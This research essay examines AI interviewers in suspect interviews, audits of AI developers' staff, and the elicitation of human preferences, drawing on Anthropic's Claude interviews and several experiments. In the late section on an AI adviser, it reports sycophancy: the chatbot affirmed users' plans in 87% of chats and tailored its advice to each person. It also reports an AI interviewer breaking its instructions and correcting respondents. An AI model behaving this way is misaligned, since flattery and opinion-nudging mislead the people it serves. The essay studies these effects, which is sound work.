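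Ströfer and colleagues (2016), in *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars*, tested whether such signs depend on what suspects think they are talking to. Students played a manager and came across an urgent contract they weren't allowed to sign. Most signed it anyway. The experimenter then confronted them and had an avatar question them. A letter advised each student to tell the truth, lie throughout or lie only about the signature. Sensors measured skin conductance, a common measure of arousal that rises with sweating.

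A hidden person operated the avatar, but the researchers left this ambiguous and asked the students afterwards what they had believed. Of the 79 students analysed, those who lied throughout were more aroused than those who told the truth, but only among students who leaned towards thinking a human was in control.

This is partly because honest students were more aroused when they thought they were talking to a computer (p = 0.033). The researchers suggest that these students, who had broken a rule without meaning to, may have doubted that a computer would understand. A lie detector based on arousal could therefore wrongly flag honest people who are nervous about being questioned by a machine.

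The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so students who suspected a human may have differed in other ways. This matters because in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, witnesses who guessed that a computer ran the avatar gave more accurate accounts, but telling people what ran it made no difference.

*Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016) reports that interviews actually run by software caused arousal in a laboratory test where some participants had committed a mock crime. This does not show that an automated interviewer can tell who is lying.

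Ströfer and colleagues recommend indicating to suspects that a human controls the avatar, but their study did not measure disclosure, because a letter had told every student how to answer. If software controls the avatar, this is a lie that a defence lawyer could exploit. The SimSensei results also suggest that people may disclose less if they believe a human is in control.

### Asking the staff of AI developers

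Safety auditors and treaty inspectors may want to know whether an AI developer skipped a safety test or secretly trained a model that an agreement prohibited. They can examine documents and computer logs, but staff may know what the company left out of them.

None of the experiments described here had an AI interview a developer's staff about their employer. The closest is a study by Manodnya and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, in which a small language model interviewed technical staff at companies. The staff reported positive experiences, and the model's questions scored 4.06 out of 5 for relevance. Neither result shows whether an engineer would reveal something her employer wants to hide.

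AI developers also pose problems that a university payroll office does not. If only five people know about a test result, a detailed account can identify its source even without a name. Staff may not trust an interviewer model made by their own employer, and the employer won't want its secrets passing through a competitor's model. An auditor could avoid much of both problems by running an open model on its own computers. Staff also know better than almost anyone how to steer a language model away from a subject.

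The main attraction is that an AI interviewer could question everybody on the same day. Suppose a developer has 200 technical staff, ten of whom know about a secret training run. If each of the ten has a 20% chance of revealing it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

False reports also add up. If 1% of staff who know nothing of a secret run report one anyway, out of confusion or spite, an innocent company with 200 staff has an 87% chance of producing at least one such report. A guilty one has a 98% chance of producing at least one report, true or false, so a single report is almost no evidence either way.

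Several reports that agree on a date or a data centre would be much stronger evidence, provided the interviewer had not supplied those details. The 89% figure is also too high, because the ten insiders don't decide independently. They share an employer, and perhaps a lawyer who tells them what to say. In a country that punishes people for talking to inspectors, all ten may stay silent.

### When the answers could count as evidence

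If staff expect to be punished for talking, a lack of reports is not evidence that there were no problems. They need protection from retaliation, and they need to know before the first question what that protection is and who will see their answers and names.

U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, considers anonymous reporting systems better where legal protection is weak and the threat to whistleblowers is high. It favours confidential systems, in which the receiver knows the person's name but keeps it private, where the law requires whistleblowers to identify themselves or where they may have to testify.

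Investigators should also keep the full transcript, including the AI's questions, along with its instructions and the model version. Without the transcript, nobody can tell whether the witness or the chatbot first mentioned a detail, such as a car. An AI's summary isn't enough, even if the witness has approved it, because people agree too easily with a chatbot's version of what they said.

The chatbot that Minhas and colleagues tested produces a digitally signed report that nobody can alter. The signature proves what the person wrote and when, but not that the account is true.

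Keeping the full interview record conflicts with protecting the speaker, since deleting it is one of the better ways to stop people from reading it. An independent body could hold the original and give investigators a version without identifying details, releasing more only when a case depends on it. The speaker should also get a copy, partly to protect her in case her employer later disputes what she said.

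The questions have to be neutral, so the interviewer should never introduce a fact the speaker hasn't mentioned or tell her that she is right. Instructions alone don't guarantee this, as the children's interviews showed. Auditors should therefore test the interviewer on people who have watched a known event, and count the leading questions it asks and the false details people report. Auditors should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

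An answer given to an AI is best treated as a lead to check against other evidence. An auditor can compare an admission about hours worked with door records, and an inspector can compare a claim about a training run with electricity use or chip logs. If no record exists, matching accounts from two people who hadn't yet been able to talk to each other are stronger evidence than one very detailed account. A company shouldn't discipline anyone based on a chatbot transcript alone, and the accused person should be able to see and challenge both the questions and the answers.

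Finally, people need a way to reach a human. Some will want to know that somebody has understood them and intends to act, and Gao's telephone results suggest that this support affects whether they report at all. A company that replaces its hotline staff with a chatbot may lose those reports, and it can't easily find out how many.

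## What follows for eliciting human preferences

Nobody can check what people say they value against a record, the way an auditor can check an employee's reported hours against door records. AI developers still ask about values because they need to know how people want a model to behave so they can train it accordingly, and policymakers ask because they have to decide which risks to regulate. Both would benefit if people were franker with an AI interviewer than with a human one. But even frank people can give different answers depending on what they think their answers will be used for and how long they have just spent discussing the subject.

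### How AI interviewers collect preferences

Developers often learn preferences by having people pick the better of two answers, which shows what they chose but not why. Li and colleagues (2023) instead had language models ask people questions and infer their preferences from the replies. A program that recommends news could, for instance, ask whether a reader avoids stories about crime. Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) used chatbot interviews to collect values for training. Mistakes matter more there, because a wrong value in training could affect everyone who uses the model rather than a single reader.

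A chatbot could also summarize a person's values and ask them to approve the summary, but their approval would be weak evidence that the summary was accurate. Respondents in Barari and colleagues' survey readily confirmed a chatbot's doubtful categories.

Anthropic runs a much larger programme, which began with the 1,250 interviews that Wen and Li later searched for identifiable people. According to Anthropic (2025), a version of Claude interviewed the 125 scientists, 1,000 people from the general workforce and 125 people in creative jobs, all recruited through crowdwork platforms. Researchers gave the model their aims, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. The model drafted a plan and questions, and after the researchers edited them, it interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes. A researcher then analysed the transcripts with the model's help, and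 a separate AI tool grouped the themes and counted them.

Including the hypotheses in the prompt seems unwise, because the model may then write questions that favour the answers the researchers expect. Human review reduces this risk, but the reviewers had the same expectations as the researchers.

Anthropic published the transcripts and shared the findings with its advisory boards on economics and higher education. It also said such conversations could help improve Claude's character and training, and inform the policies the company supports.

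The second round, in December 2025, was open to Claude's users. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions, such as what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one category and their worries into as many as applied. The most common wish was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14%). The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%).

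Anthropic says these interviews inform how it builds Claude. It also planned to study whether Claude improves people's lives over time and to further research the economic harms people mentioned. These uses are sensible, though they mostly concern what to study next.

No small team can read 80,000 interviews closely. O'Connor (2026), in *هل يبوح الناس للذكاء الاصطناعي بما لا يقولونه للبشر؟*, the Arabic version of her *Financial Times* column, worries that researchers will end up neither conducting the interviews nor reading the answers. In an experiment at Ohio State University, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, had a language model summarise why people supported letting undocumented immigrants stay in the United States. A policymaker who read only one of the summaries would have misjudged supporters'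 most common reasons. That summary rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record as only moderately so, but when a model labelled the answers individually, 49% of supporters had mentioned criminal records and 14% had mentioned families.

The individual labels were much better. The researchers checked 300 and found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful. Anthropic also classified conversations one by one, so its percentages are probably more reliable than a model's general impression of the transcripts would be.

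### Answering as a teacher

When Anthropic invited users to the second round, it said it would use what it learned to improve its models. People who know an AI will learn from them may answer according to how they want the AI to behave, even if they would behave differently themselves.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game to test whether people change their behaviour when training an AI. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. A player who only wants money should accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair. In five experiments, people changed their behaviour to teach an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to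 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two similar, earlier experiments by the same researchers. Participants responded to 24 proposed splits of $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. In the second experiment, one group heard that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Another group heard that their choices would train an AI that only other people would meet, and a control group heard nothing about training.

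Both training groups rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (p < 0.001 for each) and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69). The published statistics imply an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations for each training group, compared with about 0.4 in the first experiment. Whether an offer came from an AI or a human made no significant difference, so people's beliefs about the purpose of their choices seem to have mattered more than who made the offer.

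Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little in these games. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had won in it. If every amount came up equally often, a person who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about five cents on average. People might teach an AI differently if each rejection cost them a day's pay.

The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about AI training in every round, while the control group saw neither. The picture may have made people feel watched, and the SimSensei experiment suggests that this alone can change behaviour. A control group that saw the same picture and a message that the researchers were recording the round would have separated the effect of feeling watched from the effect of teaching an AI.

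In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals in a later session. A selfish player would have accepted unfair offers to teach the AI to do the same. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, so they don't seem to have been calculating what would benefit them later. The researchers take this as a sign of intuition more than deliberation.

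This behaviour may not be a distortion. It is a problem for a developer who wants to predict which offers people will accept, because the training data would make people look fussier than they are. But a developer who wants to know how an AI should divide money may prefer the teachers' answers, since people can reasonably want an AI to be fairer than they are.

But people have a reason to exaggerate when their answers are used to train a model. Suppose a developer asks users how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and trains it to match the average. Someone who wants a 6 but expects most people to say 4 can bring the average closer to 6 by answering 10. They would be misstating their preference to get the result they want, and an interviewer that made them less afraid of judgment wouldn't stop them.

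In the 2024 experiments, the change also outlasted the training. People who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they played again, even though they were told that their choices would no longer train anything. A developer that collects preferences this way may therefore also change them.

### When the interview changes the opinion

The Ohio State experiment tested whether an AI interview changes people's opinions even when nobody mentions training. In December 2024, Austin and colleagues asked 2,243 Americans about two issues: whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. They randomly assigned people to one of five versions:

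- rating each issue on a seven-point scale
- rating it, then explaining why in a text box
- rating it, then discussing it with an AI interviewer
- discussing it with the AI first, then rating it
- discussing it with the AI only

Everyone rated both issues at the end of the survey, after questions about personality and politics. The researchers could therefore see who in the first four groups had changed their minds.

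People who talked to the AI first were more supportive of immigration, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. Their views on tariffs showed no such shift. Before rating each issue, this group also saw a sentence saying they had now "discussed this and thought it through". That sentence may have encouraged some people to give answers that seemed more considered, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference.

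The AI interview made people who had already rated the issues more likely to change their ratings later. The table compares these interviewees, and those who had only a text box, with people who gave no explanation.

| Compared with giving no explanation | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed their rating after a text box | 6 points (2 to 11) | 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Extra share who changed it after an AI interview | 13 points (9 to 18) | 8 points (4 to 11) |
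| Extra shift towards the extremes after a text box | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Extra shift towards the extremes after an AI interview | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

People became more polarised after AI interviews, a finding emphasised in the abstract, but the shifts were tiny on a measure that could run from −3 to 3. On immigration, a plain "why?" question produced almost the same shift. Giving reasons may push people slightly towards the extremes regardless of who or what asks for them. The more distinctive effect of the AI interviews was that more people changed their answers at all.

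The instructions may have contributed to this. Austin and colleagues told the interviewer to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their thinking, and asking about counter-arguments invites people to think of some. The AI broke its instructions in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. Automated checks flagged it for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and the researchers think these figures may be too high.

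The experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show whether an AI changes opinions more than a human asking the same follow-ups would. It also measured the changes within a single survey that took most people less than 15 minutes, so it's unknown whether they lasted until the next day.

### Asking Claude's users about AI

Anthropic's interviews are also harder to interpret because Claude was asking about AI on behalf of its own maker. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat with Claude may be reluctant to say that AI is ruining their profession, just as people were polite to a computer tutor. Others may use the interview to protest, since they finally have the company's attention.

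Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem after the first round, warning that people knew an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have changed what they said. Almost 98% of the professionals rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% would recommend the format. Figures that high are a little suspicious, although paid participants in online studies may just be easily satisfied.

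The professionals' accounts of their work also differed from Claude's usage data. In the interviews, 65% said they mainly worked with AI rather than having it do tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were collaborative. People may well have made their use of AI sound more respectable than it was, but the figures could differ even if everyone told the truth, because the first counts people and the second counts tasks. For example, someone who works with AI on six tasks out of ten counts fully towards the 65%.

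Politeness didn't stop everyone from criticizing AI. In the second round, about 12% complained that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable. One American user blamed Claude for reinforcing an inaccurate view of family problems.

Anthropic (2026) also ran a survey without an AI interviewer, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans online. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Among the people Claude interviewed worldwide, 67% were positive about AI overall. A person can like AI and distrust the companies that make it, so the gap need not come from politeness to the AI interviewer.

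The answers about jobs are a better comparison, though still a rough one. In the YouGov survey, 64% of people worried about AI displacing jobs, while about 25% of the North Americans Claude interviewed raised jobs or the economy. The survey included people who never use AI, but even among those who used it at work every day, 54% were worried, so differences in AI use explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the format, because survey respondents were given a list of 20 possible harms, while Claude's interviewees had to think of their own.

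None of these studies changed who people thought had made the interviewer, so the studies can't measure politeness or protest directly. Researchers could measure them by having the same model ask the same questions under the name of Anthropic, a competitor or a university. If people criticised Anthropic's products less under Anthropic's name than under the other names, that would suggest politeness, while more criticism would suggest protest. If some people were polite and others protested, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

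### A popular adviser that changed little

People can enjoy talking to an AI, and even admire its advice, without doing anything differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advisers rather than interviewers in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, but their experiment gives reason to doubt that every conversation with an AI will change people's preferences.

Participants in a £97 lottery decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice (*d* = 0.91) and the AI as more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92). The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice.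 None of these differences in donations was statistically significant.

The published test implies that the AI's advice could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1, compared with no advice. The study therefore doesn't show that the AI had no effect. It is fairly good evidence against a large increase in generosity, but much weaker evidence against a moderate decrease.

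The AI also gave people little reason to change their minds. It affirmed their plans in 87% of the chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. The researchers conclude that it adapted to the person it was talking to. An AI interviewer that adapts like this may do little to change people's preferences, but may make them more confident in whatever they said first.

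These results are compatible with those from Ohio State. Changing a survey answer about immigration costs nothing, while a larger donation costs money if you win. The people with advisers had also named a provisional amount before chatting, and some may have wanted to stick to it. In the bargaining games, people did pay to teach an AI fairness, but only a few cents. Conversations with AI probably change people's answers more easily when little or no money is at stake, but an experiment that varied the stakes would be needed to confirm this.

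### Frank answers and considered ones

Candour means saying what you think without tidying it up for the listener. A considered judgment is what you think after weighing the reasons for and against. An AI interviewer could encourage candour by making people less afraid of being judged, and could help them reach considered judgments by asking good follow-up questions. But a person's candid answer can differ from their considered one.

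In the Claude interviews, many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what this would make possible, some who had wanted AI to handle their emails said they wanted more time with their families. A Colombian office worker was glad that AI had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks".

Anthropic treats the second answer, about family, as the underlying desire, and it may be right. But asking people what hope lies behind a wish presupposes that there is one. Some of them may have just wanted fewer emails and mentioned family because it was a respectable answer.

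The creative professionals in the first round show that both kinds of answer can be sincere. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many acknowledged that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Wanting control is plausibly their considered judgment, and the admission is a candid account of what they do. A developer would conclude that they are happy to hand over control if it studied only their behaviour, or that they never do if it asked only about their principles.

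One argument for using the considered answer is that it draws on more reasons. In the Ohio State experiment, people interviewed by the AI gave on average about 0.75 more reasons on immigration, and 0.63 more on tariffs, than people who answered in a text box. People might also be more likely to stand by an answer they have thought through.

An interview can influence which reasons people give. Tariff supporters who rated the issue before the interview were more likely to mention domestic production, while those who were interviewed first were more likely to mention protecting jobs. People who have already stated a position may also look for reasons to defend it. Austin and colleagues say that researchers have no clear answer about which response is the "true" attitude.

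Whether to use people's first answers or the ones they give after hearing objections depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know whether people will use a feature should care most about their first reactions, or better, what they do when they can try it. There is a stronger case for using the later answers to set a rule that will bind other people, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request, because the rule's supporters ought to have heard the objections. Even then, it matters whether people reach the same view when a different interviewer raises the objections in a different order.

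### Checking a stated preference

The most useful check is to assign the interviewer at random. Some people would talk to an AI, some would talk to a trained human, and some would fill in a form, all with the same main questions. A difference between answers to the AI and answers on the form could come from the AI's follow-up questions or from how people feel about talking to it, so a good design would also give some people an AI that asks no follow-ups.

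Anthropic could do much of this cheaply. If it had given a plain form to a random 1% of its 80,508 participants (about 800 people), it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is about half the size of the immigration shift in the Ohio State experiment.

Researchers can randomise other features in the same study. They could tell some people that their answers will train a model and others that they are only for research, provided both statements are true. They could also vary the order of the questions. Claude asked people what they hoped for, then how AI might develop in ways that go against those hopes. Given that order, it isn't surprising that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it.

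Anthropic notes that this overlap between hopes and fears was much weaker for some subjects, which it wouldn't expect if question order caused it. But order could affect some subjects more than others. Asking half the participants about their fears first would be a better test of whether order caused the overlap.

The second check is to compare what people say with what they choose when they have to give something up. For example, someone who tells an interviewer that privacy matters more than money could later choose between a payment and keeping his chats out of a training set. The payment has to be large enough to matter to him, unlike the few cents in the bargaining games. His choice isn't conclusive either, because he may sell his data cheaply without understanding the risk, or because he needs the money. Many of the preferences developers ask about, such as how an AI should talk about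 religion, are also hard to test with a payment.

The third check is to ask again weeks later, ideally through a different interviewer. The researchers should also ask people who had no interview the first time, because survey answers drift even without one. If the interviewed group still holds its new view after a month, the interview probably did more than bring a few arguments to mind. That wouldn't prove the new view is better, because the bargaining games showed that people can also keep a habit they acquired while teaching a machine.

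Other researchers should be able to recode a sample of the transcripts to check whether a developer's AI has classified people fairly. Publishing transcripts can expose the speakers, so participants should first have a chance to remove identifying details, with the kind of help that *Disclose with Care* tested. If first answers, considered answers and paid choices still disagree, the developer has to decide which its model should follow and should tell the people it interviewed about its choice.
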